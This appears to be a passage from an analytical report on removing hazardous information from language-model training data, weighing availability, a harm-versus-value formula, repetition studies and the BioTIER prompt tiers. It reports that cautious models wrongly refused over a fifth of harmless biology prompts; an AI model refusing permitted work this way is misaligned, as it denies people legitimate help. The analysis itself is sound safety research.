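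One of RAND's findings suggests that the gap matters. Of the datasets RAND thought might have some significance, a surprisingly large share, about 40%, were analytical tools that combine information, such as websites that let users compare many facilities at once. However, RAND considered most of these tools easy to duplicate.

The order of the questions also matters, because under the guidelines a dataset that fails the uniqueness test never reaches the comparison of costs and benefits, however dangerous it is. That is reasonable if availability is all or nothing. If availability is partial, such as when half of searchers find something within two hours, it makes more sense to lower the estimated benefit of removal and still compare it with the costs.

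### Weighing harm against value

The comparison itself is simple to state. A developer should remove content when the expected harm avoided exceeds the value lost. For a single piece of information, the first quantity is:

expected harm avoided = m × e × s × h

Here *m* is the number of people who would try to misuse the information with the model's help. The filtering effect, *e*, is the extra share of them who would get and recognise the information if the model were unfiltered. Getting the information raises each person's chance of carrying out the whole project by *s*, and *h* is the harm from one success. Availability affects the criterion through *e*, because a filter makes little difference to people who would find the information anyway.

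This example uses three items from an unnamed subject: a principle in every textbook, an obscure but public procedure, and a review article that gathers results scattered across many papers. The numbers are invented, and harm and value are on the same arbitrary point scale.

| | Textbook principle | Obscure procedure | Review article |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who would misuse it (*m*) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
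| Share who get it with a filtered model | 98% | 20% | 30% |
| Share who get it with an unfiltered model | 99% | 60% | 50% |
| Filtering effect (*e*) | 1 point | 40 points | 20 points |
| Added chance of success (*s*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harm from one success (*h*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Expected harm avoided** | 100 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| **Value lost** | 5,000 | 2,500 | 8,000 |
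| Harm avoided ÷ value lost | 0.02 | 16 | 1.25 |

The developer should keep the principle and remove the procedure. Removing the review is barely justified, and may not be if the papers it draws on stay in the training data, because the filtered model could then put much of the review together itself. If this raises the share of people who succeed with the filtered model from 30% to 45%, the filtering effect falls to 5 points and the harm avoided falls to 2,500, so the developer should keep the review.

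Nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack or how much harm one would do. If the harm were 100 times greater, removing even the textbook principle would pass the test, at 10,000 points against 5,000. If it were 100 times smaller, removing the procedure would avoid only 400 points of harm, and the developer should keep all three. A rule that looks precise can therefore justify removing all three items or none, depending on how much harm someone assumes an attack would do.

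The *order* of the three items is more reliable. If the number of attackers and the harm from a successful attack are the same for each item, changing either figure multiplies every ratio by the same amount, so the procedure stays first, the review second and the principle last. A developer who can't estimate the chance of an attack can still decide what to remove first. This is the best argument for using availability to set priorities, though specialists must still estimate how much each item would help.

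The value lost is also hard to estimate. RAND was asked to assess the benefits of public access to geographical data and found that researchers had made little progress in measuring them. For training data, a developer can test a filtered model on science questions, but the scores won't show how many hours a virologist loses because of the filtering.

### Fifty documents and one fact

The decision rule can go badly wrong if a developer applies it to documents one at a time. Suppose 50 documents state the same fact, and each has a 10% chance of teaching it to the model, independently of the others. The chance that the model learns the fact is:

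1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

| Documents left in the training data | Chance that the model learns the fact |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% |
| 49 | 99.4% |
| 25 | 92.8% |
| 5 | 41.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Deleting all 50 documents that contain a fact removes that fact completely. But a reviewer who considers each document separately will exempt all 50, because deleting any one of them achieves almost nothing while the other 49 remain.

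Suppose the fact is the obscure procedure, and deleting every document that contains it loses 2,500 points of value from other useful material, 50 points per document. Deleting them all avoids 40,000 points of harm. If harm rises in proportion to the chance that the model knows the procedure, deleting just one document avoids about 23 points of harm, less than the 50 points of value it loses. If each document is assessed separately, none is removed, although removing the whole set is clearly justified.

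The same difficulty arises in the geographical guidelines, which warn that withholding data works only if everyone with similar information also withholds it, and advise organisations to consult each other. A developer is better placed than a mapping agency because all 50 copies are in its own training set and it can delete them together. To do that, it has to judge the fact and then apply the decision to every document that states it.

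Fifty copies may also mean that the fact is easy to find online, in which case deleting them prevents less harm. But we can't tell from the count alone, because all 50 might be specialist papers. The table also shows that if a filter misses five of the 50 copies, the model still has a 41% chance of learning the fact.

### How repetition affects learning

This is a toy model. Real training doesn't give each document a fixed, independent chance of teaching a fact, and experiments suggest the calculation is wrong in several ways.

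The chance that a model memorises a text depends on the size of the model and of the training set. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on data in which they had inserted texts, such as made-up biographies, between 0 and 256 times. The models memorised more as the number of copies rose. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text, and the same number of copies had less effect in a training set five times as large. A single copy was enough to raise scores on some of the inserted test questions.

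Timing also mattered, as the finished model did not retain the texts when they appeared only in the first quarter of training. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) had similarly proposed that models never learn facts that appear too rarely, however long training lasts. If so, deleting some of the copies could space out the rest enough to prevent learning.

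The strongest evidence for a threshold comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mix, and about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. A smaller model, trained on a mix with 20% biographies, remembered almost nothing from them even after about 3,000 exposures to each one. Gu and colleagues explain that a model with limited capacity uses it first for whatever most improves its predictions overall.

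In the toy model, deleting half the documents leaves a 92.8% chance of learning the fact. If there is a threshold, the same deletion could leave almost no chance, so even an imperfect filter could be effective. Developers shouldn't count on this, because the biographies took up far more of the training data than weapons documents would, and Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls as models get larger.

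Other experiments suggest that deleting documents may do less than the toy model predicts, because models also learn facts from text that never states them outright. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this on Olmo 2, an open model. They picked facts, such as a country's capital, that the model had learned during a short stretch of training, then replaced some of the documents in that stretch and trained the model on it again.

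| Documents replaced | Share of the stretch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those that mention both terms, such as "France" and "Paris" | 0.5% to 4.7% | Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above a simple guessing strategy |
| Those that mention either term | 17.3% to 43.7% | The model did not learn the facts |

The first filter was already broader than one that removed explicit statements, because only some of the documents that mentioned both terms contained the answer. It still left much of the learning intact. The comparison probably understates a real filter's effect, since the model had read earlier documents about the same facts, which Nadkarni and colleagues left in place. But the filter that worked completely had to replace up to 44% of the text, more than any developer could give up.

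They also used a standard search method to choose documents similar to exam questions. On general-knowledge questions that the larger model had recently learned, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 46.8%, compared with a baseline of 26.9%. Searching for related text is therefore fairly effective at finding the text a model learned from, but it misses a good deal.

Deleting exact duplicates still leaves the same fact in different words, and varied wording may teach a fact better than exact repetition. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one repeated statement with models trained on varied restatements. Those that saw only the repeated statement were worse at applying the fact or combining it with others, though they often got the answer approximately right. Wei and colleagues also found that their larger model could recall personal details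 from paraphrased biographies. When the number of copies was high, it recalled these details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact duplicates did.

The toy model's main lesson still applies. One document rarely determines whether an AI model knows a fact, so the filtering decision should cover all the text that teaches it. How much of that text a developer must delete is an empirical question, and the answer for a small model may not hold for a large one.

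### Giving a classifier information it cannot see

Even a good rule about availability is hard to apply, because a classifier's only input is the text itself. Two web pages may explain a camera repair in nearly the same words, even though a hundred other sites have copied one explanation and the other covers a shutter that nobody else has written about. The classifier cannot detect this difference in availability.

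The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the related point that whether a piece of data is harmful depends on its context, and that the many languages on the web make filtering harder still. Availability is an especially awkward kind of context because it depends on what other documents contain, including ones the developer never collected.

People therefore have to judge availability beforehand, by topic or by claim, and pass the decision on through the labels:

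1. Specialists divide the hazardous subject into claims, or into narrow topics where there are too many claims to list.
2. Searchers, or specialists if there is no time for a search audit, estimate how available each one is.
3. The developer decides whether to remove each claim or topic, counting all the documents that teach it.
4. The labelling instructions give the decisions but not the reasons for them.
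5. People or a large model label example documents, and the classifier learns from those.

Leaving out the reasons matters because instructions that marked certain claims as dangerous and hard to find would help an attacker. But labellers who don't know why a claim is on the list may handle unusual cases badly.

The geographical guidelines offer some help with the first step. They tell agencies to look for unique information rather than unique documents, because something shown on only one map may also be listed in a telephone book. Similarly, a training document can be one of a kind even if everything in it is common knowledge.

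Filtering by claim is more precise than filtering by topic, but harder to do. A rule for the topic "old camera shutters" is easy to write, but it treats the name of a part, which most searchers find, the same as the advice about marking the lens, which few find. A rule for each claim would separate them, but a typical repair guide contains both, so the developer must either discard the guide or remove only the filtered passage. For maps, the guidelines recommend the second option if agencies can change the data safely and still leave something useful, for example by telling the public that a site stores a hazardous chemical without giving the quantity.

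The choice of judges will affect the result. According to the guidelines, security advisers tend to overestimate the risk from data and are unlikely to consider the full range of other sources. Specialists in the subject may underestimate it by assuming that beginners know what they know. A language model used as a labeller could make the same mistake, because it has been trained on far more than any beginner has read. A search audit of even a small sample would show whether the judges tend to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

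The labels also go out of date. If someone publishes a clear guide to an obscure procedure, the case for removing that procedure from the training data becomes weaker, but the developer can correct the label only for the next model.

### BioTIER's three categories

Biology already has something close to this kind of rule. BioTIER, the prompt collection Marshall and colleagues used to compare refusals, divides biological content into three sets.

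| Set | Content | Proposed treatment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The narrowest and most dangerous topics, a tiny share of biology | Exclude from training data and refuse general users | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Restrict to models for verified scientists | 149 |
| Related Biology | Harmless biology, and safe questions about risky topics | Always answer | 144 |

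The last set covers availability by including "benign, high-level or commonly known information about risky topics", which Marshall and colleagues say models should never refuse to provide. They wanted to mark the safe side of the boundary as well as the dangerous side, so 10 of the set's 24 themes are close to the boundary.

"Commonly known" is much narrower than "public". A procedure in a single overlooked thesis is public, but hardly anyone knows it. Exempting only commonly known information therefore avoids the main defect of exempting everything public, while still protecting the textbook principle in the worked example. The criterion also applies to information about a topic rather than to a document, which helps when the same information appears in many documents.

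It doesn't specify who has to know the information. The 15 specialists who wrote the prompts all had PhDs, and the prompts went through three rounds of expert review. This process is well suited to judging danger, but may be a poor way to judge what is commonly known outside biology. The labels on each prompt include its theme and the estimated skill of the person asking, but not how easy the answer is to find.

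BioTIER tests whether a model refuses a question, whereas a filter must classify documents. Many documents would fall into more than one set. A review article, for example, might contain pages of harmless background and a table from the most dangerous category. The middle set is also a problem because a filter can't check whether the user is a scientist. A developer who followed the proposal would need a separate model, or another form of controlled access, for approved users.

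The results suggest that the boundary is hard to draw in practice. Marshall and colleagues found that the two most cautious models wrongly refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts, mainly on themes close to the boundary. Yet most of the 52 models answered every prompt in one theme from the most dangerous set. Their developers may have overlooked the theme or thought the information too widely available to be worth refusing, but the refusal rates don't show which.

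### What developers say they filter

The documents that developers published in 2025 and 2026 contain little about availability. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic scored documents only for harmfulness, and describe no test of whether the information was available elsewhere. In the examples they used to compare classifiers, answers to hazardous test questions counted as harmful and answers to ordinary science exam questions as harmless, regardless of how widely available the information was.

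They suspected that harm was hard to define in written instructions, because their filter got worse when they added a second check by a large model that followed such instructions. A definition that also covered availability would presumably be even harder to write, which is another reason to account for availability in the labels.

The term list in *Deep Ignorance* is matched only against the words in each document, so it can't account for availability directly. It may do so by accident, because a list of technical terms tends not to flag introductory text, which is usually the easiest to find and understand.

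Reflection considers availability, but only after training, when it can no longer change what the model was trained on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares the finished model with other open-weight models, but its account of pretraining filters mentions no such comparison.

Developers may have more detailed private criteria, and they have good reason not to publish a list of hazardous claims. But without telling an attacker what to look for, they could say whether their criterion exempts public or commonly known information, who judges what qualifies, and whether those judges consider documents one at a time.
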